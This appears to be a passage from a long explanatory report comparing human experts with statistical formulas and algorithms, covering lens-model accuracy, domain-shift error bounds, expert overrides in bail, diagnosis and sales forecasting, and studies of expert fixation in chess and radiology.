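The models in that paper are old, but later work has found the same pattern. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, forecast how much American share prices would swing from day to day. A simple linear formula had an error of 0.5751, and one neural network had an error of 0.5752. The team also trained pairs of networks with the same design, starting weights and data, but different training algorithms. The sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of the typical error, while their predictions differed by 5% to 17% of it. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that separately trained copies of a language model come to agree faster and more reliably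 on common words than on rare ones. Rare cases contribute little to an average score, so training constrains how a model handles them less.

Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits whose ink colour tracked the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images. When the team altered single digits so that shape and colour no longer matched, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels 26% of the time, exactly as often as colour-based labels did. The paper also considers any two rules that fit everything a data source can ever produce but disagree on some share of altered cases. It proves that no method of learning from that source can guarantee an expected error on altered cases below half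 that share, however many examples it gets.

All these studies compare machines with other machines. A human expert and a program share neither training nor design, so they could probably differ at least as much as two copies of one program.

### Where each side loses its accuracy

The predictors in the two-cue example apply their rules perfectly, but real experts do not. An expert and a formula can therefore tie because they lose accuracy in different ways. The equation that Goldberg used to compare judges with models of themselves makes this clear. Psychologists call it the lens model equation, after Egon Brunswik's account of judgment, in which people see the world through cues as if through a lens:

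rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here rₐ is the person's accuracy (also called achievement), Rₑ is how predictable the outcome is, Rₛ is how consistent the person is, and G, called matching, is how close the person's weights come to the best ones. C covers any valid use of patterns or of information outside the listed cues.

Suppose C is zero and the outcome is moderately predictable, with Rₑ = 0.7. An expert has good weights (G = 0.9) but applies them inconsistently (Rₛ = 0.7). A formula is perfectly consistent (Rₛ = 1) but has worse weights (G = 0.63).

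- Expert: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.44
- Formula: 0.7 × 1 × 0.63 = 0.44

This is a realistic level of accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* finds an average achievement of 0.42 across 43 judgment tasks. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) finds a higher average of 0.55 across 259 tasks, many of them in laboratories. The averages for matching and consistency were 0.81 and 0.80, so people lost about as much accuracy to poor weights as to inconsistency. If they had applied their own weights consistently, they would have averaged about 0.64.

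Averaging several experts' judgments can reduce their inconsistency. If five experts have the same weights and their lapses are independent, the average of their judgments has a consistency of about 0.91, and achievement rises from 0.44 for one expert to 0.57 for the average. As more experts are added, it approaches 0.63. In practice, averaging would help somewhat less than this, because Rₛ is also low when a person consistently follows a pattern that no weighted sum can capture. Averaging doesn't improve the formula, which gives the same answer every time. Someone has to correct its weights, which requires records of outcomes.

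A shift can alter the other terms. If all the cues become less informative in proportion and Rₑ falls to 0.5, both sides drop to 0.32 and remain tied. If the best weights change instead, G changes by a different amount for each side. The expert's matching might fall from 0.9 to 0.6 while the formula's rises from 0.63 to 0.8, giving the formula a lead of 0.56 to 0.29. A different change in the weights could put the expert ahead. A shift can also affect the expert's consistency, because unfamiliar images may make a person's judgments more erratic, while the formula's consistency stays at 1.

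If five experts all give a cue the same wrong weight, averaging their judgments will not remove the error, so a panel gives no protection against a change in the cues. It could even hide the problem, because its members would agree more closely than their accuracy warranted.

### A limit on error in a new place

None of this gives a number for how badly a predictor might do at a new hospital. The best-known attempt to provide one comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a class of possible predictors, a source (the place that supplied the training cases) and a target (the new place). For any predictor h in the class, they prove that

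ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

In words, the error rate in the new place is at most the sum of three things. The first, ε_S(h), is the predictor's error rate in the old place. The second depends on d(S, T), which measures how much the cases differ. It is twice the largest change, between the old place and the new one, in how often any two predictors in the class disagree. The third, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates in the two places that any single predictor in the class can achieve. If no predictor in the class works well in both places, λ is large and the bound guarantees little. In practice, the bound also includes an allowance for estimating d from a limited sample.

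The proof compares h with h*, the predictor that does best across both places. In the new place, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They can disagree there at most ½d more often than in the old place, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding ½d to these errors gives the bound.

Suppose the class contains only the expert's rule and the machine's rule from the two-cue example, and both are used at hospital A. Each had an error rate of 0.20 at the original hospital. Their rate of disagreement rises from 0.32 to 0.50, so ½d is 0.18. The expert's rule has the lowest combined error across the two hospitals, 0.20 at each, so λ is 0.40. The bound on the error rate at hospital A is therefore 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.40 = 0.78 for both rules, although the true error rate there is 0.20 for the expert's rule and 0.50 for the machine's.

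The bound cannot rank the two predictors because only its first term depends on the predictor, and that term is equal when they tie. Even if the bound were lower for one predictor, that predictor could still have the higher error, because the bound only limits how large the error can be. The bound is also hard to apply to real experts, because nobody can write down the class of rules that a radiologist might be following.

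Researchers can estimate d without any diagnoses by training a program to tell the old cases from the new ones, but λ depends on the true answers in the new place. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) calls evaluating λ directly "generally impractical". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why the true answers are needed. Two new places can have cases that look identical but different true answers, so a method that has learned only from the old place cannot guarantee low error in both.

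*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared practical methods for estimating accuracy from unlabelled cases and found that they failed on data sets with strong shortcuts, where a warning would be most useful.

### Which changes break a tie

If the machine and the expert make the same mix of errors, a tie breaks when the shift changes a cue that only one of them relies on. The machine did worse at hospital A, where brightness changed, and the expert did worse at hospital B, where the edge of the shadow changed. If both use the same cues but weight them differently, as in the example of 2X + Y and X + 2Y, the one that gives more weight to the changed cue loses more accuracy. If they use the cues in the same way, they get worse by the same amount and stay tied, even though both may now be too inaccurate to use.

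## Do experts improve on a formula by overriding it in unusual cases?

Experts who override a formula, setting aside its recommendation in a particular case, often justify this by pointing to something the formula leaves out. Meehl agreed that this can be a good reason. In his example, a table gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies, but the professor has broken his leg, so no sensible person would still rely on that figure. The table doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data behind it. A broken-leg case is one in which a rare fact, absent from the formula, clearly reverses the formula's prediction.

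People don't need past records to predict that a professor with a broken leg is unlikely to go to the movies. They only need to know that a broken leg makes it hard to get about, and that going to the movies involves getting about. People can sometimes handle a novel case this way, by recognising it as an instance of something familiar.

Meehl thought that few of the exceptions clinicians make are like this one. His 1957 article lists four features of the broken leg:

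- It is an objective fact, which anyone can check.
- Its correlation with staying at home is nearly perfect.
- It does not interact with other facts about the person. A broken leg keeps a police officer at home as surely as a professor.
- The prediction does not depend on any doubtful theory of human behaviour.

A psychologist who tells a parole board that a prisoner's answers to an inkblot test reveal hidden remorse has weak grounds for overriding a formula that predicts reoffending. The reading is an interpretation, its link with reoffending is weak at best and may vary from one prisoner to another, and the theory behind it is disputed.

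In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, Meehl argued that we mostly have to use our heads, because nobody has a formula for most questions. When there is a formula and an expert disagrees with it, he thought the expert should very seldom override it unless the case is as clear as a broken leg. He proposed that clinicians record how confident they were in each prediction, so that researchers could later check whether the confident departures were right more often than the formula.

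### The cost of false exceptions

Suppose a formula answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Twenty are true exceptions, and the formula gets all of them wrong. It gets 80% of the other 980 right. An expert recognises 18 of the 20 exceptions but mistakes 82 ordinary cases for exceptions, and reverses the formula's answer in all 100.

| Cases | Number | Formula right | Right after the overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
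| Exceptions the expert reverses | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Exceptions the expert misses | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary cases the expert reverses | 82 | 65.6 | 16.4 |
| Ordinary cases the expert leaves alone | 898 | 718.4 | 718.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 784 | 752.8 |

The expert catches 90% of the exceptions but gets about 31 fewer answers right than the formula. An expert who caught all 20 exceptions and reversed nothing else would raise accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.4%.

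Overriding a formula's yes-or-no answer fixes an error if the formula was wrong and creates one otherwise, so overrides improve accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. In the example, the formula is wrong in about 34 of the 100 cases.

An expert can improve on the formula even if fewer than half of the overrides are true exceptions, because the formula also makes some errors on ordinary cases. If the formula is right in a share a of the ordinary cases, and the expert picks among those cases at random, then true exceptions must make up more than 1 − 1/(2a) of the overrides. This threshold is 37.5% when a is 0.8, so an expert who catches 18 exceptions can also override up to 30 ordinary cases without doing worse than the formula. The threshold rises as the formula becomes more accurate on ordinary cases, reaching 47% when a is 0.95.

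The break-even point moves if one kind of error is worse than the other. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as ordering a needless biopsy, a doctor should override a formula's all-clear whenever the chance of cancer is above one in eleven. Those overrides are worth making even though most of them will be wrong.

Twenty overrides would be too few for Meehl's check. An expert whose overrides are right 34% of the time will typically get about 7 out of 20 right, but an expert who is right half the time would do that badly or worse about 13% of the time. With 100 overrides, an expert who is right half the time would get 34 or fewer right only about once in a thousand times.

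### Experts who can see the formula's answer

In 1984, Leli and Filskov tested how well clinicians could diagnose progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. According to the 1989 *Science* article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, a rule derived from one set of cases correctly identified 83% of a new set. Working from the same data, inexperienced clinicians correctly identified 63% and experienced ones 58%. When they could also see the rule's results, these figures rose to 68% and 75%, but both groups would have done better by always following the rule. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this means harmful overrides outnumbered helpful ones by 15 per 100 cases in the inexperienced group and by 8 in the experienced group.

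*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports the same result from the few other settings studied, including one in which Goldberg showed his rule to judges of MMPI profiles. In another, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people which of several baseball players had won a most-valuable-player award. They told everyone, correctly, that the player whose team finished highest had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by following the rule every time.

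Dawes ran a more direct test of supposed exceptions at the University of Oregon, where he helped select graduate students in psychology. He had found a cut-off on grades and test scores that would have eliminated 55% of the applicants the committee went on to reject, and none of those it accepted. The following year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he secretly included any applicant below it who seemed to have a strength that the scores missed. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every one of them, there was an applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength. The experiment shows how a strength can look decisive to someone who considers one file at a time, but not when they compare that file with the rest of the pool. It doesn't show that the rejected applicants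 would have done badly as students.

Experts have sometimes beaten a formula by knowing more. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of critically ill patients in which a specialist predicted outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The specialist had examined the patients and taken their histories, while the system used a fixed set of measurements. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than doctors did. Dawes and colleagues conclude that experts should improve their models by adding whatever they think is missing and testing whether it helps. This is good advice for facts that come up often, such as a patient's general appearance. It is harder to follow for a rare fact such as a broken leg, because there may be too few past cases to estimate how much weight it deserves.

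### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Courts that use risk scores provide a much larger test. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges chose which defendants could go free before trial. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm added up points for factors such as age and criminal record, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

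When a judge jails a defendant against the formula's advice, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released, so nobody can check directly whether the override was right. This is a serious obstacle to Meehl's plan for checking exceptions. Angelova and colleagues got around it by using the court's shift system, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among their defendants was close to what it would have been if everyone in that group had been released. The team extrapolated from the pattern across judges to a release rate of 100%, which let them estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, at the same release rate as each judge.

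By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The judges' choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, on a base of about 16%. The team also estimates that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. That figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, because it depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released, against 15.9% of those the judges did release. The 14.7% estimate could easily be off by a point.

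The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records, so they probably did better because of how they used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, the team built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' own release decisions from the recorded data, much as Goldberg had built models of his psychologists. The better judges outperformed this model, which suggests that they added something useful. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had.

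In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Years of experience did not predict which judges did well. Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive, which seems right, since 10% of 62 judges is only about six people. Each judge had about 610 cases and 110 overrides on average, but the estimates were still generally too noisy to identify reliably which judges beat the algorithm.

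Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, write an algorithm's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded data. They write a judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information that the algorithm lacks, such as a gang tattoo, and ε is noise from things like fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. When a judge overrides the algorithm, both U and ε affect the decision. The six or so good judges in the bail study seem to have been better at separating the relevant information from the noise.

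Judges in that court had little opportunity to find a broken leg. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted under five minutes. Most of their extra information came from items in the report that the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness or a court officer's note that the defendant might be dangerous. A longer conversation might have revealed more, but it might also have added noise. Dawes and colleagues cite a study of Pennsylvania parole decisions in which interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects. None of the ratings correlated above 0.06 with how parolees did over the following year, while a formula using three items from their records had a correlation of 0.22. The prisoners who made the worst impression probably weren't paroled, which would lower the interviewers' correlations somewhat.

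### Why a second bail study favoured the judge

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests in which a judge decided whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signed promise to return. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and roughly eight facts about criminal history.

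Seeing the algorithm's recommendation made little difference. The judge went against it in roughly 30% of cases, agreed with it about 6 percentage points more often when it was shown, and made about as many errors either way. The team estimated that the algorithm alone would have imposed cash bail on considerably more people who would not have been arrested again. They found no clear difference between the algorithm and the judge in how often each would release people who went on to be arrested.

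However, when Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the judge departed from the recommendation, they found that the judge did not necessarily override it correctly. Much of the disagreement between the two bail studies comes from how they score a decision. Angelova and colleagues adjust the algorithm's threshold until it releases as many people as the judge does, then count misconduct among those released, so an algorithm that is too harsh is not penalised for it. Ben-Michael and colleagues score the recommendations without adjustment and count each needless demand for cash bail as an error.

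An invented example shows that the same judge and the same algorithm can produce both results. Of 100 people arrested, 25 would be arrested again if released. The judge sets bail for 20 people, including 7 of the 25. The algorithm recommends bail for 40, including 16 of the 25. The 20 people it rates as highest risk include 10 of the 25.

| Who decides | People given bail | Needless bail | Released and arrested again | Total errors | Rearrest rate among released |
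|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 13 | 18 | 31 | 22.5% |
| Algorithm as it stands | 40 | 24 | 9 | 33 | 15% |
| Algorithm at the judge's release rate | 20 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 18.8% |

By the Wisconsin method, the judge does better than the algorithm, with 31 errors to 33, and the gap grows if needless bail counts double. The algorithm does better by the other method, with a rearrest rate of 18.8% against the judge's 22.5%. The algorithm ranks people by risk better than the judge does, but it recommends bail at too low a risk. If the two kinds of error count equally, bail makes sense only for someone who is more likely than not to be arrested again. Only 25% of cases in Dane County led to a new arrest, so a tool that often recommended bail was bound to recommend it needlessly in many cases.

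Across all the Wisconsin cases, the judge clearly did better than the algorithm only if a needless demand for bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is arrested again. Below that ratio, the results are inconclusive, though the algorithm didn't clearly do better at any ratio Ben-Michael and colleagues tried. The results are provisional, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the team presents them as an illustration of its method.

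The algorithms differed too. The mid-Atlantic city had built its own, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times, which may have given it an advantage. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons of judges and algorithms have produced mixed results overall, and that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, partly because judges override them so often.

### Managers who adjust sales forecasts

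Companies that forecast demand for their products have an advantage over courts because they eventually see how much of every product sold. Software usually produces the first forecast, and planners change it when they think they know better, such as when a promotion is coming. Judging a change to a number is slightly different from judging a change to a yes-or-no answer. If the software forecasts 600 units and a planner raises this to 650, the change improves the forecast only if sales exceed 625, the midpoint.

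*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies. At three of the companies, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier article on the same companies, explains the difference in a way that fits Meehl's account. A large change risks an embarrassing mistake, so planners are likely to make one only when they have solid information about a coming event. Many small changes had no such basis. Planners sometimes seemed to tweak a forecast just to show that they were doing their job, and they easily found stories to explain random movements in a sales graph. On average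 the companies changed 75% of their forecasts, and the food manufacturer changed 91%, which is probably far more than the share that involved a broken leg.

The planners' optimism hurt accuracy even more than their tinkering did. At the three companies where adjustments helped, they cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. The error would have fallen by more than 20 points if the planners had made only their downward changes. More than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction.

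Large adjustments may have succeeded partly because the software's forecasts were weak. Some of the companies fitted their statistical methods to as little as six months of data, and a planner can improve a poor forecast without special knowledge. At the fourth company, a retailer, planners' upward changes doubled the average error from 32% to 65%, but the planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than the most likely level of sales. Scoring those estimates as sales forecasts made the planners look incompetent, much as a lenient judge would look in a study that counted only rearrests.

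Later data are less encouraging about adjustments as a whole. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Statistically correcting the adjusted forecasts for the planners' biases made them more accurate, so at least some of the planners' errors were predictable.

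These companies had both the overrides and the outcomes, so they could have done Meehl's check. Fildes and Goodwin found that 69% of the companies they surveyed claimed to record the reason for each adjustment, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

### When exceptions become common

The expert in the 1,000-case example lost 31 correct answers because true exceptions were so rare. The expert caught 90% of exceptions and wrongly reversed about 8% of ordinary cases. Suppose 200 of the next 1,000 cases are exceptions and the expert behaves the same way. The formula gets 640 right. The expert gains 180 correct answers on the exceptions and loses about 40 on the ordinary cases, for a total of 780. At these rates, overriding improves accuracy once exceptions make up a little over 5% of cases.

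So if a person's overrides do harm in normal times, that doesn't prove they would after a large distribution shift. But the calculation assumes that the expert can still recognise 90% of the exceptions, which is doubtful if the expert has never seen that kind of exception. None of these studies tests that assumption. The bail data of Angelova and colleagues end in March 2020, when conditions were changing most and the pandemic led the city to suspend its algorithm.

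Experts can also err by deferring too much. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites a finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues that people tend to blend their own judgment with an algorithm's recommendation, so they rely on the algorithm too much when their own information is valuable and too little when it isn't. Someone who did this would lower the professor's chance of going to the movies from 90% to only 50% after hearing about the broken leg, and would also slightly lower the forecast for a colleague who merely looked tired.

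The results for the better bail judges and for planners' large adjustments are reasonable evidence that people sometimes have decisive information that a formula lacks. But most of the judges, clinicians and planners in these studies overrode the formula too often, and their feeling that a case was special was a poor guide to whether it was. In an unfamiliar case, an expert's objection is most useful when the expert names a specific fact that someone else can check and that would change the prediction regardless of the other facts.

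## How well do human experts cope with unfamiliar cases?

To correct a formula's answer on a new kind of case, an expert must recognise that something about the case is new. Experts vary in how well they do this, and the same person may do it well in one task and badly in another. Even if a system and a group of experts are equally accurate on one set of cases, the experts' accuracy may change as much as the system's on a different set.

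### When intuition is reliable

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had drawn opposite lessons about experts. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments that exposed errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under severe time pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to settle when professional intuition deserves trust, and they report that they expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

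Both accept Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition, in which a cue brings back something stored in memory that supplies the answer. Skilled intuition therefore needs cues with a stable relation to what happens next, and a person who has learned them through enough practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Predicting share prices fails the first condition, because prices already reflect any public information that would predict them. Psychotherapists often fail the second, because they get little clear feedback on their long-term predictions.

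Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he infected the patients.

Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers disagreed about experts largely because they had studied different professions. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, he found real expertise among livestock judges, soil judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and photo interpreters, among others. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were good at some of their tasks and bad at others.

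Many of the experts who lost to formulas in the older contests were clinical psychologists, admissions committees and judges, all from Shanteau's second list, so those contests may make experts in general look weaker than they are. But Shanteau found that expertise develops more readily when the thing being judged doesn't change, as with a soil sample. With a few exceptions, such as test pilots, the successful professions may owe part of their success to subject matter that changes little.

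### When the environment changes

Kahneman and Klein's account implies that experts will keep recalling the same answers to a cue after its meaning has changed. A nurse moving from an adult ward to a neonatal one could have this problem, since a few signs of infection in newborns are the opposite of those in adults. The wrong answer might come to mind as quickly as a right one and feel just as convincing. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people have no inner signal that distinguishes sound intuitions from faulty ones, and that confidence is a poor guide.

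How fast the expert recovers should depend on feedback. Suppose a cue that used to give the right answer 80% of the time becomes worthless, and the expert is now right half the time. Over 20 cases the expert will typically get about 10 right, whereas an expert whose cue still worked would get 10 or fewer right only about once in 400 runs of 20. Someone who learns each outcome within the hour could notice the change in a day or two. A breast radiologist could not, because at the cancer rate in the Google trial they would have to read the mammograms of about 2,500 women to meet 20 cancers, and would learn of the missed ones only when they came to light later.

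Klein and Kahneman stress different dangers here. Klein has in mind people who do one job and occasionally meet a strange version of it, such as firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding. He thinks real experts often realise that such a case is odd. Kahneman worries more about people who unknowingly apply their knowledge to a different question, like an analyst who understands a company well and assumes they can therefore tell whether its shares are cheap.

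### Chess masters and random positions

Chess is convenient for testing experts on unfamiliar material because ratings measure skill precisely and experimenters can rearrange the pieces. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a position for five seconds to a master, a good club player and a beginner, then asked each to rebuild it from memory. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master had no advantage.

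Strong chess players remember random positions slightly better than weak players do. Textbooks reported for decades that they had no such advantage, based on three people and a handful of random boards. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments of the same kind, and in 12 of them the strongest group remembered more of the random positions than the weakest. Players rated 400 points higher (two standard deviations) recalled about five more pieces from real positions and about one more from random ones. Gobet and Simon attribute the advantage on random boards to masters having stored so many patterns that a few turn up by chance.

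So the advantage of skill shrank by about four-fifths on material unlike anything the players had seen, but skill didn't become a handicap. Random boards are an extreme case, and the task tests memory rather than judgment. But milder changes also reduce recall. *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) cites experiments in which players recalled a position less well when they saw it in mirror image, although a left-to-right reflection keeps every attack and defence between the pieces.

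### Fixation on a familiar solution

Bilalić and colleagues tested whether an expert's knowledge can hide a better answer. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. The team gave strong chess players a position with two wins. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that every good player knows, and the other was less familiar but took only three moves. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Those who missed it then saw the position again with one piece moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second version.

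| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the short win with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | more than 5 | 100% | not needed |
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

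The familiar win made most of the experts perform like players about three standard deviations below them, who would normally have almost no chance of beating them. The groups were small, and the Masters' 18% is only two players. But a second experiment, which used four more typical problems and told players to find the best move, gave a similar pattern. Grandmasters and International Masters together succeeded 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%.

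Strong players don't seem to know they are prone to this. The team showed both wins to 12 other experts, who guessed that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one. The players who failed to find it also believed they had searched properly. A later review by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, describes how they tracked the eyes of Candidate Masters working on the same position. After spotting the smothered mate, the players said they were looking for a shorter win, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate.

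These players lost nothing by missing the shorter win, since a five-move mate still wins the game. Sheridan and Reingold (2013) found in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* that all of the experts avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. Fixation is probably most harmful when the familiar answer looks good enough and nothing on the board or in the patient contradicts it.

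The third experiment in the 2008 paper comes closest to a real change of circumstances. Twelve specialists in one line of play first solved a position with its standard plan. They then correctly rejected the plan in a second position, where one piece stood on a different square. In the third position, the piece was still on that square, but several other changes made the plan work again. Four of the five Grandmasters found this solution, and none of the other seven players did. Most players mentioned the plan but dismissed it.

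Bilalić and colleagues also describe a study in which Frensch and Sternberg changed the rules of bridge. Changes to the deep structure of the game disrupted experts more than novices, yet the experts still played better. So experts can still be the best people to ask when conditions change, even if their performance drops the most.

### Radiologists and the gorilla

In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe ran the best-known demonstration of experts missing something strange. They asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Into the last set they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of 14 articles, reports that 20 of the 24 radiologists missed the gorilla. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those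 20 had looked straight at it.

All 25 of the untrained people who took the same test also missed the gorilla, so the result is no evidence that expertise blinded the radiologists, though people sometimes tell the story that way. If the two groups had been equally likely to notice the gorilla, the chance that all four people who did were radiologists would have been about 1 in 20, which is a weak hint that training helped.

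Another study in the review used findings that, unlike a gorilla, a radiologist needs to report. Fifty radiologists searched seven chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three failed to report the mass, and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall, where people searching for lung nodules have little reason to look. Neither years of experience nor the number of scans they read each week predicted who would notice these findings.

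Outside medicine, experience has sometimes helped. In a simulated traffic stop, about 58% of police trainees missed a gun in plain view on the dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers. But officers have reason to expect guns, and Hults and colleagues suggest that training may work by making more things expected, without improving people's ability to notice what is truly unexpected.

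Equipment that helps with the main task can make this worse. In one experiment, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model head that contained a stray screw and a misplaced optic nerve. Those who saw anatomical outlines drawn over the picture steered more accurately, but only one of 15 noticed either problem, compared with 12 of 17 who used an ordinary display.

### Dermatologists and political forecasters

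Unfamiliar cases are often ordinary ones that an expert has rarely seen. For example, many doctors have had less practice with skin disease on dark skin than on light skin. Matthew Groh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed photographs of 46 skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors in 39 countries. The dermatologists were right 38% of the time and the primary-care doctors 19%. Both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

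The four-point loss is about a tenth of the dermatologists' accuracy and a fifth of the generalists'. It is much smaller than the gap between the two groups, so dermatologists looking at dark skin were still far more accurate than generalists looking at light skin. Some of the loss may come from the photographs, because they make redness harder to see on dark skin. The doctors also could not examine the patients, which probably lowered all of these scores.

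Political forecasters face new circumstances all the time. Philip Tetlock collected long-range predictions from 284 experts over many years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Kahneman and Klein, the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Tetlock also found that they couldn't beat simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue.

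This kind of extrapolation rule misses every turning point, so experts who were good at foreseeing turning points should have beaten it easily. Presumably they foresaw some, but lost the accuracy they had gained when they predicted other upheavals that never came, much as the expert in the 1,000-case example lost more accuracy on false exceptions than he gained on true ones. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment, which they consider too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead. Tetlock also found, as Bilalić and colleagues recount, that when events proved the experts wrong, they tended to keep their theories and discount the evidence.

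### What experts can do with a strange case

Some experts nevertheless adapt well. In a 1986 essay, *Two Courses of Expertise*, Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who carry out a familiar procedure quickly and accurately, from adaptive experts, who also understand why it works and can change it when circumstances change. This distinction explains nothing if we call people adaptive only after they have solved a new problem. The chess experiments avoid this circularity because the players had earned their ratings beforehand. The higher-rated players coped better, which is evidence against the idea that expertise always makes people rigid. But the players who coped were mostly among the best in the world, and hospitals can't rely only on doctors of that standing.

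People may notice when a case is unfamiliar. Kahneman and Klein treat this as a mark of true expertise, and cite accounts of physicians who sensed that a patient didn't fit any familiar category. They give no figures for how often physicians do this, or how often they mistake a familiar kind of case for an unfamiliar one. Laboratory results are discouraging. In an experiment that Bilalić and colleagues mention, people looked at playing cards with the wrong colours, and many reported a black three of hearts as an ordinary red one even after a full second.

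People can also ask for more information. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested doctors on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctors started with a short summary and had to request each further detail or test. On average, they diagnosed 20% of cases correctly. They were generalists who had to work without colleagues or reference books, so the figure is a better measure of how a doctor does alone on a very hard case than of what a hospital can do.

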